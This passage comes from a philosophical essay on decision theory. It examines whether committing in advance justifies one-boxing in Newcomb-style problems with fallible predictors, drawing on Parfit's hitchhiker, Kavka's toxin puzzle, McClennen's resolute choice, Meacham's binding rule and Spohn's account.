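The result is different in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. With the 1993 payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and nothing, suppose the peer cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. If her predictions are 60% accurate, a sincere cooperator averages $1.20 and someone who only pretends averages $1.80. Cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the other player $2, so pretending earns more unless it lowers the chance that the peer cooperates by at least 50 percentage points. A causal agent would therefore have no reason to bind herself before the conversation.

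A sincere person may also fail to convince a peer. Yudkowsky discusses a game by the philosopher Edward McClennen in which two players, Row and Column, can each cooperate or not, and Column moves second. The payoffs, with Row's first, are:

| | Column cooperates | Column does not |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row does not | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by not cooperating, whatever Row does. Row expects this and doesn't cooperate either, so both get 2. If Column could bind himself to cooperating and Row knew it, Row would cooperate too, and they would get 4 and 3. But if Row doesn't know about the commitment, Column gets 1, his worst outcome.

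Suppose Row recognises the commitment with probability v and otherwise assumes that Column is unbound. Binding himself then gives Column 1 + 2v on average, which is more than 2 only if v is above 1/2. If making the commitment lowers his payoff by 0.2, v must be above 0.6. Yudkowsky notes that Column would do better to commit to cooperating only if Row cooperates. This gives Row the same reason to cooperate, and Column still gets 2 if Row fails to recognise the commitment. His average payoff is then 2 + v, minus any loss from making the commitment. If there is no such loss, the commitment is worth making whenever there is any chance that Row will recognise it.

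## Whether advance commitment makes the later choice rational

A causal theorist can advise people to become one-boxers before the predictor examines them and still think that taking one box afterwards is a mistake. Others argue that if it was rational to become a one-boxer, it must also be rational to take one box when the time comes.

On Schwarz's account, someone who has bound herself completely has nothing left to decide, so the question of whether her later choice is rational hardly arises. The dispute is about someone who still has a decision to make, whether or not she has prepared for it.

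### From a good disposition to a good act

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined being stranded in a desert. A driver who can tell what he will do offers to rescue him for a reward, which he can pay only once he is home. By then he will be safe and will have no selfish reason to pay. If the driver foresees that he won't pay, she will leave him behind.

Suppose the rescue is worth M to the hitchhiker, the reward is K, and the driver predicts correctly with probability R. Someone who would pay can expect R × (M − K), and someone who wouldn't can expect (1 − R) × M. Being disposed to pay is better when R is above M/(2M − K), or about 0.50025. The threshold is the same as for transparent boxes, because the hitchhiker also knows the forecast before he chooses. At an accuracy of 0.6, payers average $599,400 and non-payers $400,000.

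On the view David Gauthier defended in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), it is rational for the hitchhiker to pay. The argument has two steps.

1. A disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if a person who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other.
2. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to perform the acts it leads to.

The same argument supports taking one box. The predictor's accuracy, R, matters only to the first step, which fails when R is below the threshold. Above the threshold, Gauthier's conclusion is equally firm whether R is 0.51 or 0.99.

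*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes a writer, AdamBell, who once took Newcomb's problem as proof that irrationality sometimes pays. He changed his mind when he decided that he should ask which decision theory leads to the greatest payoff, not which decision has the best payoff at the time. But this doesn't explain why the best theory to have followed should determine what to do now.

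Parfit denied that an act must be rational if it was rational to acquire the disposition to perform it. In one of his cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Gauthier could answer that his principle concerns ways of making decisions, and that the drugged man is hardly making decisions at all.

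David Lewis agreed with Parfit about the boxes. He wrote in 1981 that two-boxers are not rich because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". This isn't quite right, because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever her reasons. If a hypnotist has given a woman a strong distaste for the transparent box, she takes one box rationally, even according to CDT, and probably finds the million. But Lewis can still say that a person who wants only money would gain by becoming someone who will later throw away the thousand dollars.

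A fallible predictor also creates cases in which Gauthier's second step is especially hard to accept. Suppose the researcher who threatens a trading program with a virus misjudges one program in ten. A program that would refuse to pay loses $15 million on average, and one that would pay loses $90 million, so a disposition to refuse is rational. But the researcher still releases the virus against one refuser in ten, which a perfect predictor would never do. That program loses $150 million if it refuses and $100 million if it pays. Gauthier's argument implies that it should refuse, although its disposition has already failed to protect it.

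### The toxin puzzle

A chooser may also be unable to acquire the right disposition just by deciding to. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, explores this with a billionaire who pays you a million dollars if a brain scanner finds at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin, whether or not you later drink it.

The contract requires you to form the intention yourself and prohibits the obvious shortcuts. You may not hire someone to kill you if you don't drink, or pledge to give your wealth to a political party you hate if you don't. You also may not use hypnosis or arrange to forget the relevant facts.

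Kavka thinks you will find it impossible or extremely difficult to intend to drink the toxin. He takes an intention to be a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting, not a command you could give yourself at midnight. The million-dollar prize is a reason to intend to drink, but it isn't a reason to drink. He compares intentions to beliefs, which you also can't form just because they would be useful. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement that ordinary rational people couldn't form the intention simply by deciding to.

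Gauthier held that once you have sincerely formed the intention to drink, the rational act is the best one compatible with that commitment, which is to drink. Someone who accepts this expects to have a reason to drink, so she can form the intention and collect the money. But the money is not evidence that Gauthier is right. If she doubts his theory, she can't make herself believe it for a million dollars, just as she can't make herself intend to drink for that sum.

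A less accurate scanner reduces the expected reward for intending to drink, but the puzzle remains. If the scanner is right 60% of the time, the intention still raises your expected winnings by $200,000, and you still have no reason to drink the next day, which is what makes the intention hard to form.

The size of this obstacle depends on the chooser's decision theory. Suppose she follows CDT and tries on Monday to form the intention to take one box on Friday. If she foresees that on Friday she will have a reason to take both, she is in Kavka's position. If she doesn't foresee it, she may form the intention sincerely and then lose it when she thinks it through. Neal's rules allow her to reconsider this way.

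A follower of EDT has less trouble. She expects the opaque box to be closed on Friday, so if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, she expects to have a reason to take only that box. That reason disappears if both boxes are transparent. It also disappears if the predictor reads only her intention on Monday and she remembers it, because the intention then screens off her act from the forecast. In both cases she has the same difficulty as the follower of CDT.

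### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen thought a rational person could stick to a good plan without being forced or threatened into it. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) contrasts two kinds of planner. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and considers only plans she expects to carry out. A resolute chooser finds the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution.

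Before the examination, a sophisticated follower of CDT expects to take both boxes unless something stops her, so she is willing to pay for a binding contract. A resolute chooser gets the same benefit without paying. McClennen counted this in favour of resolute choice because he thought rationality should be "a positive capacity, not a liability".

McClennen's proposal of resolute choice has to answer Kavka's argument. If the chooser's reasons on Friday are only the effects of taking one box or two, a resolution made on Monday gives her no reason to leave K behind. McClennen therefore has to hold that having resolved on the best plan is itself a reason to follow it. Someone who already accepts this can easily defend resolute choice, but the money she would gain by accepting it is not evidence that it is true.

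The best plan depends on the predictor's accuracy, which the chooser may learn more about after making her resolution. Suppose she resolves to take one box because she thinks the predictor is right 90% of the time, and then discovers that it has been guessing. Sticking to the plan would cost her K and gain her nothing. She should therefore have resolved to take one box unless she learned that the accuracy was below the threshold. She can't make the exception as broad as "unless taking one box has no good effects", because, by her own causal reasoning, that will be true on Friday however accurate the predictor is.

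Resolute choice doesn't help someone who first hears about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. She has made no resolution, so she takes the best act available, which is two-boxing if she reasons causally. On this view, a person who thought about the problem last month should take one box, while another with the same beliefs and desires, facing the same predictor, should take both because she learned of it too late. McClennen noticed this gap and, in a footnote, left open the possibility of going by what one would have resolved if one had considered the matter earlier.

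### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham states a rule of this kind in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). He was responding to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had argued in 2004 that some apparent failures of decision theory show only how useful the ability to bind oneself is.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne give an example that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number, she could keep nearly all the apple and stay in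 Eden. They conclude that Eve does badly because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

Meacham replies that this amounts to saying Eve would be fine in a different situation. A causal theorist also can't use this excuse if the predictor made its forecast before she was born, because any commitment she made would come too late to affect it.

His alternative is to perform the act that one would have bound oneself to perform. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem a person might face. Its value is

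Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, u(w) is the value of w, and ic(w : CS) is the person's initial probability for w on the supposition that she follows the strategy CS. That supposition can be read causally or evidentially, which gives two versions of the rule. She finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem. She needs no willpower, foresight or earlier resolution. Meacham offers the rule mainly to show that a theory can avoid such disasters without binding, and he does not claim that it is correct.

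The table compares the recommendations for a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9. It uses the chooser's probabilities at the start of her life as the initial probabilities.

| When the predictor examined her | Resolute choice, causal | Meacham's rule, causal | Meacham's rule, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| After she had resolved to take one box | one box | one box | one box |
| During her life, without warning | both | one box | one box |
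| Before she was born | both | both | one box |
| Before she was born, and her first beliefs include what is in the box | both | both | both |

Lowering the accuracy to 0.51 does not change the table if the forecasts still depend on her strategy in the cases where she could have influenced them.

One might object that a person should act on her current beliefs rather than her initial ones. Meacham answers that the initial beliefs only rank the strategies. A strategy can assign different acts to different states of knowledge, so what she has learned still affects what she should do.

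He admits that the rule has unwelcome results. For example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably drink. The rule ranks strategies by what would happen if she followed them, without accounting for the chance that she won't. Someone who would find it hard to leave a visible thousand dollars on the table also has reason to worry about failing to follow the best strategy.

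### Which earlier standpoint counts

The rule's recommendations depend on what counts as the chooser's initial beliefs. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to give special authority to the first beliefs she actually had, and a newborn has no opinions about predictors. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. Dennis Whitcomb suggested another possibility to him, which is to use the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation.

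A person with no evidence doesn't know what day it is, so she doesn't know whether the predictor has already examined her. Let q be her probability that it has not. On the causal version of the rule, a strategy of one-boxing is worth following only if

q × (2R − 1) × M > K

With the usual sums, q must be above about 0.13% when R is 0.9, 0.5% when R is 0.6, and 5% when R is 0.51. If the transparent box held $500,000, q would have to be above 50% even with an almost perfect predictor. The less accurate the predictor, the more the answer depends on how she would guess the date with no evidence, and that guess seems to have little to do with whether she should take one box on Friday.

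Her initial beliefs may also give weight to dangers she now knows are not real. Schwarz's demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor. Suppose that, with no evidence, she would think herself equally likely to meet either, and would expect the predictor to be right 60% of the time and the demon 90%. A strategy of one-boxing with Newcomb's predictor gains her $199,000 on average if she meets the predictor and loses her $800,000 on average if she meets the demon. Under Meacham's rule, she should then take both boxes, even if she has since learned that no demon exists. If the predictor were as accurate as the demon, the gain and loss would nearly cancel out.

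A commenter on *can you control the past* agrees that it can be hard to say what one should have committed to in advance. They suggest thinking about such cases now and deciding which commitments to make from the standpoint of one's actual present self. This avoids inventing a past self who has no evidence, but it doesn't cover someone who first hears about the boxes when they have to choose.

Another approach is for the chooser to judge her plan from an earlier date, but with her present knowledge of how the problem works. The start of her life would be an odd date to pick, since her answer would then depend on whether the predictor examined her parents the day before her birth or examined her the day after. Judging from every earlier moment could give contradictory answers. Suppose that, long before the usual predictor, another predictor paid $1 billion to anyone it expected to take both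 boxes, and that both predictors are right 90% of the time. Taking one box is better by $799,000 if she judges from a moment between the two predictions, but taking both is better by about $799 million if she judges from a moment before either.

The conflict disappears if the plan is judged from a time before all the forecasts. Taking both boxes is then the better plan here, even if the earlier predictor is right only 50.1% of the time, because so much more money depends on its forecast. But that time may be before the chooser existed, when she couldn't have committed herself to anything. The plan can then be judged only by which policy would do best if the predictors could respond to it, which is close to how policy-based theories judge choices. Someone who rejects those theories will want to know why a plan that nobody made should guide the chooser now.

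### Whether the decision begins before the forecast

These proposals try to justify a choice made after the forecast. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that the decision comes before the forecast. On his view, a rational person is already committed to one-boxing when the predictor examines her, even if she has never thought about the boxes, and she later discovers this decision by reflecting. He holds that the decision causes both the forecast and the act.

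If this is right, a causal theorist has an ordinary reason to decide on one box, because her decision helps put the million in it. This holds even if the predictor is quite inaccurate, as long as its forecast responds to her decision and its accuracy is above 0.5005. Spohn placed the decision at the examination so that the chooser's awareness of an earlier intention couldn't screen off her choice from the forecast. He admitted that it sounds strange to say someone has decided a matter she has never considered, and that this might be the weak part of his account.

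Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to remove the strangeness by treating the decision as a process that runs from the examination to the final choice. They compare it to a golf swing. An injured golfer would like to protect her shoulder by easing off as soon as the ball has left the club. Nothing she does then can change the ball's flight, so easing off seems better whether or not the ball is on course. But if she plays this way, she will keep hitting bad shots, because planning to stop changes the whole swing.

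Some defenders of one-boxing think the argument for two boxes mistakenly treats the last part of a single process as a separate act. A rational person's choice fits the beliefs, desires and habits that the predictor examined. If a contestant fell ill and sent a friend whom the predictor had not examined, the friend should take both boxes, because her choice would not be connected to the forecast in this way.

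The golfer's mistake, however, is to plan to stop. If somebody caught her club after the ball had gone, the shot would be just as good. A causal theorist can agree that she should plan a full swing, but add that if she could choose again with the ball in the air, she should protect her shoulder. Unlike golfers, people facing the boxes have time to choose again. Slezak (2013) proposes predicting choices from brain activity that appears 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. Neal dismisses this proposal because so short an interval leaves no time to think. The golf comparison would suit Slezak's version of the problem much better than the usual one.

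Neal's main reply to Spohn and to Viger and colleagues is that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion. He means this in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require their choices to be exempt from the laws of nature. A woman might enter the deliberation room leaning towards one box, work through the arguments with pencil and paper, and leave convinced that she should take both, in which case she seems to have made her decision in that room.

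Viger and colleagues accept that a chooser may change her mind several times, but they say that even a last-minute change has earlier signs that a good predictor can detect. That may be true, but it doesn't show that she had already decided. A teacher may be able to predict which pupils will accept a proof once they have worked through it, even though none of them has an opinion yet.

They also offer a version with a trap door, in which opening the transparent box usually makes the million drop out of the opaque one. They suspect that few two-boxers would then take the thousand. Leaving it is rational under CDT, because taking it would usually cause the loss of the million. The example therefore doesn't show that two-boxers should leave the thousand when taking it has no such effect.

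A less accurate predictor weakens this defence of one-boxing, though Viger and colleagues say that the exact accuracy doesn't matter if the predictor's success is no accident. They claim that, apart from rare errors, a one-boxer who found the million would have found the box empty if she had taken both. At an accuracy of 0.6, errors are not rare, since 400 of every 1,000 two-boxers find the million. Either the predictor reads people's psychology poorly, or many people choose differently from what their psychology suggested when the predictor examined them. If the predictor reads them poorly, the decision may still be a single process, but the forecast depends only weakly on that process. If people often depart from their earlier states, Neal's description fits them better than Spohn's.

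High accuracy isn't enough to support the argument either. Cassandra was right 99% of the time, but she judged the graduate student only by her course, and the student need not have begun deciding about the boxes when she said what she studied. Spohn's account fits someone who made up her mind before the predictor examined her and never reconsidered, provided that the predictor detected her decision. If she reconsiders afterwards, she has a new decision to make, and it can no longer affect the forecast.
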